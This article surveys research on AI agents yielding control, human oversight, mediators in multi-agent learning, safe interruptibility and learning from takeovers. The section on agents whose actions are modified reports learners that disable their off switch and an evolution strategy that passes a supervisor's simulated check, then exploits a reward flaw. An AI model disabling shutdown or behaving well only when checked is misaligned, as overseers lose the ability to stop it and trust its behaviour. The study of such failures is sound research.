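| Policy | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Always play and trust | −32 |
| Always ask and oversee | −18 |
| Ask and oversee only at the two risky steps | about +11 |

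Overman and Bayati give about +21 for the last policy, apparently because they counted only half the intervention costs and left out the chance of stopping early. With the corrected figure, selective oversight is still clearly the best of the three.

The models learned this policy well. On average over ten runs:

| | Asks, before training | Asks, after training | Oversees, before training | Oversees, after training |
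|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky steps | about 85% | 99.4% | about 85% | 99.8% |
| Safe steps | 40–50% | 3.9% | 40–50% | 2.7% |

If the two models' choices were independent, both intervened at about 72% of risky steps before training and 99% afterwards. They also almost stopped intervening at safe steps. The results varied somewhat between runs, and in one the agent still asked at 19.3% of safe steps. Overman and Bayati describe these as ten successful runs but don't report whether any others failed.

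Several features of the test made coordination easier than it would be in practice. The agent had instructions to ask when a task was ambiguous, risky or irreversible, and the overseer had similar advice. The risky steps were built in, all the other steps were completely safe, and oversight always prevented the violation. The descriptions of the risky steps also often indicated the problem. For example, the description of the step for setting the guests' access stated that the user had given no end time. By contrast, agents in HiL-Bench had to notice the gaps themselves.

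The experiment also doesn't test whether two players can move away from playing and trusting. At the first risky step of the smart-lock task, the expected harm is 0.8 × 40 = 32. If we ignore the chance of stopping early, asking is worthwhile when the overseer oversees more than 3 / 32, or about 9%, of the time. The models started at about 85%, so each already had a strong reason to intervene.

No person took part, and Overman and Bayati leave tests with real overseers to future work. The two players were copies of the same model and read the same description of each step, so they probably agreed on most of the risky steps before training. A person and an agent that know different things, like the pair who wanted to delete files, may find it harder to coordinate.

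## Why would an agent with its own aims let another act for it?

The two language models in the smart-lock experiment shared one reward, so neither could lose by leaving a decision to the other. An agent with its own aims takes a risk when it yields control, because the other agent may use that control for different ends. Yielding may still benefit it if the other agent knows something it doesn't, or if yielding changes how everyone else behaves.

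### Yielding to a better-informed agent with a bias

*The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) applies a standard economic model of the value of information to investors and their financial advisers. The same model fits an agent that has to buy computing time for a job. The right amount, *x*, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 hours, and the buyer's loss is the square of the difference between *x* and the amount it buys. The buyer doesn't know *x*, but the supplier's agent does and wants to sell *x* + *b*, where *b* is its bias.

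If the buyer lets the supplier decide, the supplier chooses *x* + *b*, so the loss is *b*². If the buyer decides without knowing *x*, its best choice is half an hour, with an average loss of 1/12, or 0.083. Yielding is better than guessing when *b* is below about 0.289. With a bias of 0.2, the loss from yielding is 0.04, less than half the loss from guessing, but with a bias of 0.35 it rises to 0.123, and the buyer should keep control.

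The buyer could also ask for advice and then decide for itself. But if it believed every report, the supplier would add *b* to the true figure and get exactly what it wanted. Only a vague report is credible. With a bias of 0.2, the most the supplier can credibly convey is whether *x* is above or below 0.1, and the buyer then purchases 0.55 or 0.05 hours. At *x* = 0.1 the supplier wants 0.3 hours, which is halfway between the two, so it has no reason to misreport on either side of that point. In Koessler (2008), *Strategic Information Transmission*, the average loss with *n* different messages is

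1 / (12*n*²) + *b*² × (*n*² − 1) / 3.

With two messages and a bias of 0.2, this comes to 0.021 + 0.040 = 0.061, which is worse than letting the supplier decide.

| Supplier's bias | Supplier decides | Buyer asks, then decides | Supplier decides, up to a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.029 |
| 0.27 | 0.073 | 0.083 | 0.047 |
| 0.35 | 0.123 | 0.083 | 0.065 |
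| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

The last column shows the buyer's loss when it lets the supplier choose any amount up to 1 − *b*. At a bias of 0.35, yielding becomes better than keeping control once the supplier is limited to 0.65 hours. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) proved in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* that no other binding rule does better on average, even one that decides partly by chance. But the buyer has to know the bias to set the right limit.

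### Why asking can be worse than yielding

If the supplier tells the buyer the truth, the buyer will correct for the supplier's bias. The supplier expects this, so it holds information back. A buyer that gives up control can't make the correction, so the supplier uses all its information in the decision, and the buyer's only loss comes from the supplier's bias.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found more generally that yielding is better when the conflict of interest is small relative to the uncertainty. He also found that keeping a veto usually makes the delegating party worse off, unless the conflict is extreme, because a supplier that expects vetoes has a reason to adjust its proposals to get them approved, and some of its information is lost again. In the off-switch game, the power to stop an action only helped, but there the robot wanted what was best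 for the person, and the person knew whether the action was good.

The advantage of yielding over advice partly depends on the assumption that *x* can take any value. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, considers a case where *x* can only be 0, ¼, ½ or ¾. If the bias is 0.1 and the true value is 0, the supplier would like to sell 0.1 hours. A false report of ¼ would make the buyer purchase 0.25 hours, which is further from 0.1 than 0 is, so the supplier reports honestly. The buyer then loses nothing by asking, but would lose 0.01 by yielding. If the possible values were close enough together, the supplier would no longer report honestly, because it could exaggerate slightly.

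Advice is also more dangerous to agents that follow it literally. Ottaviani considers an adviser that can't tell which clients follow its recommendation and which correct for its bias. If half do each and the bias is 0.2, then in one equilibrium the adviser recommends *x* + 0.4. The clients that correct for bias subtract 0.4 and get exactly the right amount. The others lose 0.16, four times as much as if every client had followed the advice. So an agent that always follows advice may lose more because other agents are sceptical.

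An agent can also share control by degrees. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) models an organisation that acts on a weighted average of an AI system's recommendation and a reference recommendation that the organisation has validated independently. The organisation adjusts the AI system's weight as evidence about the system accumulates, but doesn't treat the system's own confidence as a measure of how far to trust it. In simulations, this policy scored higher than five other rules when the AI system was fragile, improving or good, but a rule that moved immediately towards the reference did better when the system was persistently poor.

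These weights protect against a mistaken AI system, but much less against one that has its own aims and can predict the weight. Suppose the supplier wants the buyer to purchase 0.7 hours, the reference is 0.5, and the supplier's recommendation and the reference each get half the weight. The supplier can recommend 0.9 to make the average 0.7.

### The right to decide and the power to decide

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Someone with formal authority can lack real authority because they know too little to use their right to decide. For example, a manager who hasn't studied a proposal does best to approve it if the subordinate's aims are reasonably close to her own. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority. Similarly, an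 AI agent gains real authority when its user receives so many approval requests that she stops reading them.

In one model, a principal and an agent each try to find out which of several projects is best. Suppose the principal has a 20% chance of succeeding and the agent has a 50% chance. The principal gains 10 from her own favourite project and, on average, 6 from the agent's favourite. If neither succeeds, they do nothing.

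If the principal keeps formal authority, she picks her favourite when she is informed and otherwise approves the agent's. This gives her 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 6 = 4.4. If she gives formal authority away, the agent picks its own favourite when it is informed and otherwise accepts hers, which gives her 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = 4.0. She loses 0.4 because the agent's favourite now replaces hers when both are informed.

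An agent that can't be overruled has more to gain from finding a good project. If delegation raises the agent's chance of success to 80%, the principal gets 5.2, and she gains from delegating whenever that chance is above 60%. But if she has at least a 60% chance of knowing her favourite project herself, she gains nothing from a better-informed agent that can ignore her.

Aghion and Tirole had managers and employees in mind, whose effort depends on what they stand to gain. A language model won't necessarily search harder when nobody will overrule it. It would search harder only if its training or objective rewarded getting its own way and penalized searching.

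Formal authority also affects what an agent reveals. Suppose the principal has formal authority, the agent has a 50% chance of finding its own favourite project, and the principal's favourite would give the agent only 30% as much benefit. If the agent helps the principal become informed, she will overrule it more often, so it does better to keep quiet. An agent with formal authority gains from helping her, because it can use her knowledge whenever its own search fails.

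A principal can also give up only part of her authority, by letting the agent start work without approval while keeping the power to stop it later at some loss to herself. If stopping a project reduces her payoff by 3, she will do it when a better project would add 10 but not when it would add 2. The agent keeps much of its initiative, and she can still prevent the worst choices. Many users of coding agents seem to work this way, letting the agent act and interrupting it when they see a problem. The arrangement works poorly for irreversible actions.

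### When a recommendation isn't enough

An agent may also gain by yielding to a party that knows no more than it does. The difficulty for the two robots at the doorway was that either could go first. A signal that randomly assigns one robot to go and the other to give way would solve this. Neither robot would gain by ignoring the signal, so it would work without controlling them.

The prisoner's dilemma is harder. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) uses a version in which two agents get 2 each if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 7 and the other loses 5. Defecting is better whatever the other agent does, so a recommendation to cooperate would have no effect.

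Ivanov and colleagues build on work by Monderer and Tennenholtz, who in 2009 analysed mediators that can act for agents instead of just advising them. A mediator acts for those agents, and only those, that choose to let it. (Goltsman and colleagues use the word for a third party that only recommends.) Each agent can now cooperate, defect or commit, which means handing its move to the mediator. The mediator announces that it will cooperate for both agents if both commit, and will defect for an agent that commits alone. The first agent then gets:

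| First agent's choice | Other defects | Other cooperates | Other commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Cooperate | −5 | 2 | −5 |
| Commit | 0 | 7 | 2 |

Committing is at least as good as defecting in every column, and better in the last one. If only one agent commits, the mediator defects for it, so its partner cannot exploit it. Nobody has to transfer any reward, unlike in the arrangements that reward an agent for accepting a task.

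Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, since an agent gains nothing by committing if the other is certain to defect. But this equilibrium is fragile, because committing is better if there is any chance that the other agent will commit too.

According to Ivanov and colleagues, Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that every symmetric game (one in which all players are in the same position) has a mediator under which everyone committing is an equilibrium with the highest possible total payoff. The agents only need to tell the mediator whether they commit.

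### Training a mediator alongside the agents

The proof assumes that someone already knows what the mediator should do. In a long game nobody may know, so Ivanov and colleagues train the mediator and the agents together. Each agent has one neural network that chooses its actions, including the extra action "commit", and another that estimates how much reward will follow. The agent learns only from its own experience and reward.

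The mediator has its own pair of networks, and its reward is the total reward of the agents that have committed. It learns a separate way of acting for each possible group of committed agents. Its second network estimates the reward of every agent, committed or not, so the mediator can work out how an agent would have fared had it chosen differently.

In the prisoner's dilemma, this simple objective was enough to produce cooperation. Without a mediator, the agents learned to cooperate less than 0.5% of the time. With one, they committed to letting it act for them in about 96% of games, and when both had committed, it cooperated for them about 98% of the time.

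### How a mediator loses its members

A mediator that only maximises its members' total reward may sacrifice one member for another. In a second game from Ivanov and colleagues, mutual defection gives each agent 1 and mutual cooperation gives each 2, but the second agent can also sacrifice itself, leaving the first agent with 5 and itself with nothing. The mediator chooses the sacrifice because its total is 5, compared with 4 for cooperation. The second agent can get 1 by defecting, and it learned never to commit to the mediator.

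The mediator may also be too generous to agents that stay outside. In a public-goods game, three agents each have one unit to keep or contribute. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all three. If everyone contributes, each agent gains 1. If two agents commit and the mediator contributes for both, each of them gains ⅓, while the third agent keeps its unit and gains 4/3. The third agent therefore gains more by staying outside than by joining, and neither of the other two has a reason to leave, since it would then gain nothing.

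Ivanov and colleagues fix this with two constraints. A member must expect at least as much reward as it would get outside the group, and an outsider must expect no more than it would get as a member. Each constraint has a weight in the mediator's objective, and training raises that weight while the agents' estimated rewards violate the constraint.

In the game with the sacrifice, the weight makes the second agent's reward count for more to the mediator. With a weight of *w*, mutual cooperation is worth 4 + 2*w* to the mediator and the sacrifice is still worth 5, so the mediator prefers cooperation once *w* is above 0.5. At 0.5, both outcomes are worth 5, so it can mix them equally. The second agent then gets 1 on average, just enough for it to commit, and the average total is 4.5. The trained mediator chose cooperation 60% of the time and the sacrifice 40%. Both agents committed in at least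 98% of games, and the average total was about 4.35.

In the best solution to the public-goods game, a mediator with only two members contributes for them 75% of the time. An outsider then gains 1, the same as it would by joining. The trained mediator contributed 77% of the time. Ivanov and colleagues stress that this isn't a punishment, since the members merely cooperate less when the group is incomplete. But cooperating less because someone else is absent still lowers the members' own gain from ⅓ to ¼.

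The next table gives the average reward as a share of the highest possible.

| Agents | No mediator | Mediator without constraints | Mediator with constraints | Share committing, with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 65% | 89% | 92% |
| 10 | 0% | 0.5% | 83% | 96% |
| 25 | 0% | 1% | 82% | 93% |

With ten or more agents, a mediator without constraints was useless, and only 12% to 16% of agents committed to it.

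### Longer commitment

So far each agent has committed for one step at a time. If it commits for several steps, the mediator only has to make membership worthwhile on average over that period.

Ivanov and colleagues show this with a two-step prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives the first agent −1 and the second agent 4 in the first step, and gives both agents 2 in the second. When the agents could commit for one step at a time, the first agent committed in the first step only about 1% of the time. When they had to commit for both steps or neither, it expected −1 + 2 = 1 instead of 0, and it committed 99% of the time.

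The effect was larger in a public-goods game with ten rounds, in which three agents could each contribute half of their holdings every round. If all three always contribute, each agent's holdings grow by half every round, from 1 to about 58. An agent that stays out of one round multiplies its holdings by 1.67 instead of 1.5, so free-riding looks attractive. But an agent that stays out of all ten rounds ends up with only about 16, because the other two, who end up with less than 5 each, have much less to contribute.

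When three agents could decide in every round whether to commit to the mediator, two committed to an unconstrained mediator and the third exploited them. The agents reached 14.5% of the maximum reward, compared with 48% when the mediator was constrained. When they had to decide once for the whole game, they reached 96% with the unconstrained mediator and 99% with the constrained one. An agent that must either join for all ten rounds or stay out of all ten has a good reason to join.

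A committed agent can't leave if the mediator turns out to be bad. If the steps of the two-step game were reversed, the first agent would gain 2 and then want to leave before losing 1. A longer commitment helps by preventing this, but it would also stop an agent with a better reason from leaving.

### The Pareto mediator

Some earlier mediators used their members to punish everyone who didn't join. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a restaurant-booking platform that sends all its users to the one restaurant that an independent diner has chosen. The crowding harms the users as well as the diner, so joining is risky until everyone has joined.

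In their own design, the Pareto mediator, each agent submits the action it would take by itself and states whether it delegates. If at least two agents delegate, the mediator works out what each would have received if nobody had delegated, then looks for the actions that give the delegating agents the highest total without leaving any of them with less than that. The mediator is named after the Pareto improvement, an improvement that makes nobody worse off.

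If both agents in the prisoner's dilemma above submit "defect" and delegate, the mediator has them both cooperate instead, so each gets 2 rather than 0. But if one submits "cooperate" and the other "defect", the mediator can't change anything, because no other outcome gives the defector 7. The submitted action is therefore a bargaining position, and an agent that submits "cooperate" can be exploited even when both delegate.

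McAleer and colleagues proved that in a two-player game, delegating is never worse than taking the same action oneself. This doesn't hold with more players. In the public-goods game, suppose all three agents submit "keep" and two of them delegate. The mediator contributes for both, since each then gains ⅓ instead of nothing. The third agent gains 4/3, but would have gained only 1 if it had also delegated. The guarantee ensures that an agent does no worse than if nobody delegated, but it doesn't make delegating the agent's best choice. The constraints of Ivanov and colleagues address this problem, but they reduce cooperation whenever some agents don't delegate.

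The Pareto mediator did well when agents learned by trial and error. In Cleanup, a game in which two agents must clean a river to keep apples growing, the agents learned to delegate to it every time. They never learned to delegate to a punishing mediator, because when one agent tried it, the other usually hadn't delegated, and both then received little reward. The Pareto mediator in Cleanup played a policy trained in advance to maximize total reward, so its design didn't guarantee that each agent would gain. In the experiment, however, the lower of the two rewards also rose.

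McAleer and colleagues also simulated bookings at 300 restaurants, with tastes estimated from Yelp reviews. When the estimates were accurate, the Pareto mediator did nearly as well as a central planner that assigned everyone a restaurant. When private tastes outweighed the estimates, the mediator did much better than the planner because diners could decline a bad assignment. Letting agents choose whether to yield control therefore limits the harm from a mediator that misjudges what they want.

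### Trust, computation and groups

Agents gain from a mediator only if it reliably does what it has announced. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator mistakenly cooperates for a lone member with probability *e*. If the other agent commits half the time and otherwise defects, committing is worth 1 − 2.5*e* on average and defecting is worth 3.5*e*, so committing is better only if *e* is below about 17%. If the other agent commits only 10% of the time, the limit falls to about 4%. A new mediator with few members therefore has to be more reliable than an established one.

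The mediator also has to know which agents have really committed. Ivanov and colleagues ensure this by having the mediator carry out its members' actions, and they mention cryptography as a possible alternative. During training, the mediator needs access to every agent's observations and rewards, but companies that keep their agents' records private may refuse. A mediator could also be biased, in which case each agent would face the same question the buyer faced with the supplier.

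The computation becomes harder as the number of agents grows. Three agents can form 7 groups, 10 can form 1,023, and 25 can form more than 33 million. The number of joint actions grows just as quickly. Ivanov and colleagues use one network for all groups and usually choose each member's action separately, which keeps the problem manageable but makes it harder to coordinate the members' actions. McAleer and colleagues searched through every outcome in their random games, which was possible only because the games were small. The structure of the restaurant problem allows a much faster approximate method.

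Finally, the constraints only cover agents that leave one at a time. Suppose ten agents play the public-goods game, again with doubled contributions, and each gains 1 when everyone contributes. If one agent leaves, the mediator can make leaving unprofitable by contributing for the other nine only 56% of the time. But if two agents leave together, the mediator may still contribute fully for the other eight because it has rarely seen this happen, and each of the two then gains 1.6. Monderer and Tennenholtz were mainly interested in equilibria that withstand such joint departures. Ivanov and colleagues defer this problem to future work because the number of groups that might leave grows exponentially with the number of agents.

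## How does handing over control change what an agent learns?

An agent that yields control usually keeps learning from what happens next, even though someone else chose the action. Its experience then mixes the results of its own choices with those of others. As a result, it may learn to avoid situations where others step in. It may also get no practice in situations where an expert always acts.

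Suppose a robot must choose between two corridors. The left one is worth 7. The right one leads to a room where the robot can either carry on, worth 10, or stop, worth 0. The robot would carry on, but on half its visits a supervisor takes over and makes it stop. Q-learning values the right corridor by the best action available in the room, so its estimate approaches 10 and the robot turns right. Sarsa, a closely related method, uses the value of the action that is actually taken next. This is 10 on half the visits and 0 on the others, so the estimate settles around 5 and the robot turns left.

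The right corridor yields 5 on average while the supervisor keeps intervening, and 10 once the interventions stop. If the supervisor is there only to prevent accidents during training, a robot that learns to turn left has learned the wrong behaviour.

### Learning as if nobody will interfere

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The interruptions make the outdoor job look worse than it is, so the robot may learn to stay indoors. Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody interrupted it again.

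They proved that Q-learning has this property in finite environments where the agent can get from any state to any other, and that Sarsa doesn't. A small change to Sarsa gives it the property too. When the supervisor takes over, the modified update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the supervisor imposed. In the corridor example, the modified Sarsa would also come to value the right corridor at 10.

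The proofs require the agent to keep trying every action in every state, which it can't do if a supervisor always interrupts it in one of them. The agent therefore has to ignore some interruptions, though the share it ignores shrinks towards zero. Under one permitted schedule, on its *n*th visit to a state, the agent explores with probability 1/√*n* and ignores an interruption with the same probability. On the hundredth visit it still has a one-in-ten chance of ignoring an interruption, which would be unacceptable for an emergency stop. If the supervisor interrupts it every time, the agent explores freely only about ten times in its first 10,000 visits.

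Orseau and Armstrong extended the result to an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They left open whether methods that adjust a policy directly can easily be made safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists policy gradient, the method used in the oversight game, among those that need modification to be safely interruptible. In that game, however, the agent is meant to learn from the overseer's interventions, because it has to find out when asking is worthwhile.

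### Learning from another agent's interruptions

When several agents are learning, one can adapt to interruptions of another. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over to brake, which slows both cars down. He can still take control when Bob's car is close behind, but he is afraid to brake. Bob's car can therefore learn to follow too closely, even though it loses some reward for doing so.

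No agent has a single best policy in such a game, so El Mhamdi and colleagues instead require that interruptions still let agents explore and don't affect how an agent updates its estimates after a given state and action.

Q-learners that observe every agent's actions meet this requirement. They keep a separate estimate for each combination of actions, so interruptions change how often a combination occurs but not the reward it produces. The drawback is the number of combinations, which reaches 59,049 in every state for ten agents with three actions each.

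Agents that track only their own actions fail even in a simple game. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward only if they match. The second agent prefers 1 but chooses at random 20% of the time, so choosing 0 earns the first agent a reward 10% of the time. If an operator forces the second agent to choose 1 on half its turns, that rate falls to 5%. The first agent can't tell that anything unusual has happened, so it lowers its estimate of the value of choosing 0.

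El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that agents can avoid this problem if a signal after each step shows whether any of them was interrupted, and they all discard the step if so. The proof assumes that the chance of an interruption depends on the state and the actions, not on what happens next. If a driver took over only after the car had begun to skid, discarding those steps would teach the car that it never skids. Even when the method works, interruptions can influence which of several equilibria the agents reach, because they affect which situations the agents experience most.

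### The cost of ignoring takeovers

A learner that ignores takeovers will misjudge what happens if the takeovers continue. In the corridor example, the Q-learning robot keeps turning right and gets 5 on average when it could get 7.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, tested how agents learn when their actions can be changed, using two small grid worlds. In one, the agent could disable its off switch before a supervisor used it. In the other, it could earn a small reward by drinking whisky, after which many of its moves were random. Q-learning and a modified version of Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Ordinary Sarsa and an evolution strategy, which searches for whatever policy earns the most reward, avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch. Each algorithm either accounted for changes to its actions in both worlds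 or ignored them in both.

In a third test, the agent chose between a simulated task and a real one, and could exploit a flaw in the reward in either task. If it chose the real task, a supervisor first checked whether its policy would exploit the flaw in the simulation and, if so, aborted the real task.

| Learner | Task it chooses | What it does in simulation | What happens in its chosen task | Reward |
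|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploits the flaw | Supervisor aborts | −3 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits the flaw | Exploits the flaw | 1 |
| Evolution strategy | Real | Behaves well | Exploits the flaw | 3 |

Behaving well in both would have earned a reward of 2 on the real task, but none of the algorithms learned this. The evolution strategy learned to pass the check and misbehave afterwards. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning may be preferable despite its low reward, because the supervisor can see that something is wrong.

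A designer can also change the values Q-learning learns by changing which action is recorded. If the designer records "stop" whenever the supervisor stops the robot, Q-learning values carrying on at 10. If the designer records the action the robot intended, "carry on" leads to 10 half the time and 0 the other half, so Q-learning values it at 5. The first method suits a supervisor who will leave after training, and the second suits a partner who will stay. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends recording both the proposed and the executed action, along with what triggered the takeover and how it ended.

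### How help can keep an agent weak

An agent can come to depend on takeovers even if it learns nothing false from them. Suppose again that success is worth 10 and yielding to the expert is worth 7 on average. Under a rule that considers only present abilities, a novice that succeeds half the time would always yield, and so would never practise. But suppose 20 attempts of its own would raise its success rate to 85%. During those attempts it would lose at most 2 each time compared with yielding, or at most 40 in total. Acting alone would then be better than yielding by 1.5 each time, so the novice would make up the loss within 27 further visits.

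*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models the same problem for a person who uses an AI system. Skill grows with practice and decays with delegation, and the person delegates more whenever the AI system does better. If the share of delegated work is fixed, skill settles at a single level. If the share adapts, there are two stable outcomes: full skill with no delegation, or no skill with complete delegation. With the paper's default settings, a person exactly as skilled as the AI system ends up with full skill if they start by delegating less than a third of their work, and with none if they start by delegating more. A better AI system makes the no-skill outcome more likely, although it also improves results for longer at first.

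The model describes qualitative behaviour and isn't fitted to data. It applies only partly to artificial learners, because a neural network doesn't lose skill just from being idle, though it can still miss the practice it needs.

One solution is to withdraw help on a schedule. In *EAPO* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a language model kept control but could consult stronger models while it learned to solve mathematics problems. At training step *s*, the system let it use an expert's answer with probability 1/*s*, so by step 100 it received only about one in a hundred of the experts' answers. Tested without experts, the model averaged 64.1% on three competition benchmarks, compared with 59.2% for the same model trained without experts.

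*Guide, Then Let Go* (2026) found that a teacher's guidance sped up early learning in three text environments, but that permanent guidance kept the student close to the teacher's level. When the teacher stopped guiding it, the student kept improving and eventually surpassed the teacher in all three.

### Learning in the shadow of a working controller

An agent can also learn on a system that an existing controller already runs adequately. Gassert and Althoff (2024), in *Stepping Out of the Shadows*, call this shadow mode. The controller and the learning agent both propose an action at every step. The agent learns from whichever action the system carries out, and it takes control only where it expects to do better.

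Two switching rules have been tried. Under one, the agent outputs an extra number and acts if that number exceeds a threshold. Under the other, the system estimates the long-run value of both proposed actions and carries out the one with the higher estimate.

In the test, the agent had to reach a goal in a simulated square that usually contained an obstacle. The existing controller always headed straight for the goal, so it got stuck whenever the obstacle was in the way. When the only reward was for reaching the goal, an agent that trained alone learned nothing, because it never got there. In shadow mode, the combined system did better than the controller alone. In a typical case, the agent acted behind the obstacle and the controller acted almost everywhere else.

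Under both rules, the controller still acted in more than 90% of steps after training. This was sensible here because heading straight for the goal was usually the best move. But with the first rule and a reward only at the goal, the agent relied on the controller and learned nothing useful. Gassert and Althoff solved this by penalizing proposals that differed from the controller's, which gave the agent a reason to learn sensible actions even when it wasn't in control.

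The second rule didn't need the penalty, but it let the agent act more often early in training. Because the value estimates were random at first, the agent sometimes got control before it had learned enough to warrant it. That is harmless in a simulated square but could be dangerous on a real machine.

### Returning control as early as possible

A teacher that takes over after a failure has to decide when to hand back control. If it finishes the task, the student sees a success but gets no practice at finishing. *VH-GPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) returns control at the earliest point it can find from which the student manages to finish alone.

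Their method builds on GRPO, a standard way of training language models by reinforcement. The model attempts the same task several times, and training strengthens what it did in the better attempts. If every attempt fails equally, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing. VH-GPO intervenes only in these cases:

1. The student attempts a task eight times and fails every time.
2. The system restores a late state from one failed attempt, and a frozen teacher tries to finish from there. If it fails twice, the system goes back to an earlier state, and if necessary to the beginning.
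3. Once the teacher succeeds, the system returns control to the student at various points along the teacher's route. It looks for the earliest point from which at least one of two attempts by the student succeeds.
4. The student makes four new attempts from that point, and at least one has to succeed.
5. The student then trains on the teacher's actions up to the handover and on its own successful finish. It also learns to prefer the teacher's action at the point where the two first chose differently.

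The check in steps 3 and 4 shows only that the student can sometimes finish. A student with a 20% chance of finishing from a given point would pass both tests there 21% of the time.

Li and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 model on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The next table shows the share of tasks solved, averaged over three training runs.

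| Student and benchmark | GRPO | Best other method | VH-GPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, ALFWorld | 59.4% | 92.7% | 94.8% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, WebShop | 71.6% | 75.5% | 77.3% |
| 7 billion parameters, ALFWorld | 78.1% | 94.5% | 95.6% |
| 7 billion parameters, WebShop | 71.6% | 78.4% | 79.7% |

VH-GPO's gains over GRPO are large on ALFWorld, but other methods achieved most of them without a teacher by working out more precisely which actions deserved credit. VH-GPO beats the best of these by 1 to 2 points, which on WebShop is less than the variation between runs.

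The extra attempts by teacher and student added only 1.8% to the text the larger student generated in training on ALFWorld and 2.6% on WebShop. The larger student could learn from a teacher smaller than itself, with 1.5 billion parameters, because the system kept only rescues that worked.

Tests with the smaller student on ALFWorld support an early return of control. When the teacher finished every rescued task, success fell by 7.8 points. Part of this drop may have come from also leaving out training on the student's own finishes, which lowered success by 4.2 points when it was the only change. In a cleaner comparison, the system returned control at a random later point from which the student had finished, and success fell by 4.7 points. Giving ordinary GRPO four more attempts at each selected task raised its success rate only to 64.3%, so extra practice alone doesn't explain the gain.

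With the larger student, rescues were rare. On ALFWorld, the teacher rescued 25 of 50 selected tasks, and 18 rescues passed every check. On WebShop, it rescued 29 of 150, and only 10 passed. It is surprising that so few examples would raise success by 17 and 8 points. Li and colleagues tested the parts of the method only on the smaller student. The teacher's part wasn't always short, averaging 9.4 of the 14.8 actions the teacher needed to finish on ALFWorld and 1.8 of 5.2 on WebShop.

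VH-GPO needs a task in which the system can restore earlier states and check for success. It also doesn't teach the student when to ask for help, because the teacher is gone after training.

A teacher's takeovers don't always help the student learn. *DTDD* (2026) compared training with and without takeovers in 13 settings and found that they usually helped most when the student would otherwise have stayed well below the teacher's level. The exceptions included a setting where the teacher was worse than the student, one where the student was too small to learn the recovery, and a programming task where too many takeovers displaced the student's own practice.

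### When the agent and the coordination policy both learn

In VH-GPO, a fixed procedure decides who acts. If the coordination policy also learns, it affects where the agent gets practice, and the agent's progress makes the policy's estimates out of date. Suppose a novice has succeeded in 30 of its first 100 attempts at a task, and the policy now gives that task to the expert. If the novice later improves to 80% by practising elsewhere, the policy's record will contain no new attempts that reflect the improvement. Even if the novice then made 50 more attempts and succeeded in 40, a simple average over all 150 would put its success rate at only 47%.

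In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied the problem on a real robot arm. A scheduler gives control to the learning policy, a controller that steers the arm back towards a successful demonstration, or a program written for the task. The scheduler learns by a form of Q-learning, with a penalty for using the controller or the program. A person can still take over for safety.

The system regularly forces the scheduler to give the learning policy control for a while, which keeps the scheduler from underusing it. These trial periods become longer if, several times in a row, the policy makes enough progress without straying from the demonstrated path. Dangerous failures make them shorter.

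The scheduler and the policy also have separate networks and records. The scheduler processes camera images with a frozen copy of part of the policy's network, so the images are encoded the same way while the policy learns. Each step in the policy's record is labelled with who acted, and steps taken by a helper or a person also go into a collection of demonstrations.

On a task that involved moving a ring, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its own success rate rose from zero to 88%. Across five tasks, the trained policies succeeded in 89.7% of attempts. People controlled the arm in 0.8% of training steps, but the robot still needed a lot of help, since helpers and people together controlled 56% of the steps. With HIL-SERL, an earlier method that relies on a human operator for corrections, policies succeeded in 83.7% of attempts and people controlled the arm in 54% of training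 steps.

The learned scheduler's contribution is less clear. When Lin and colleagues replaced it with fixed probabilities that gave the learning policy control 30% of the time, success fell from 88% to 75% on the ring task and from 85% to 80% on towel folding. With 60 test attempts per task, the drop on towel folding is only three attempts. Without the task program, success fell to zero on both tasks, so having a capable helper mattered more than learning when to use it.

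An alternative is to freeze one side. *UniIntervene* (2026), an earlier system from the same group, trains and freezes its estimate of how well things are going before training the module that intervenes. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, it matched HIL-SERL's success rate, but people had to control the arm in 19% of training steps. Lin and colleagues suggest that its fixed recovery behaviour didn't cover all the failures of a policy that kept changing. The two systems also had different helpers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing.

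Updating one side more slowly is a milder version of the same idea. The scheduler in *UniIntervene++* decides only when a controller's turn ends, and it calculates its learning targets with a second copy of its network, a common way to make them more stable. But Lin and colleagues didn't test different update speeds. They also kept the forced trial periods in every version that had a scheduler, so the separate effect of those periods is unknown.

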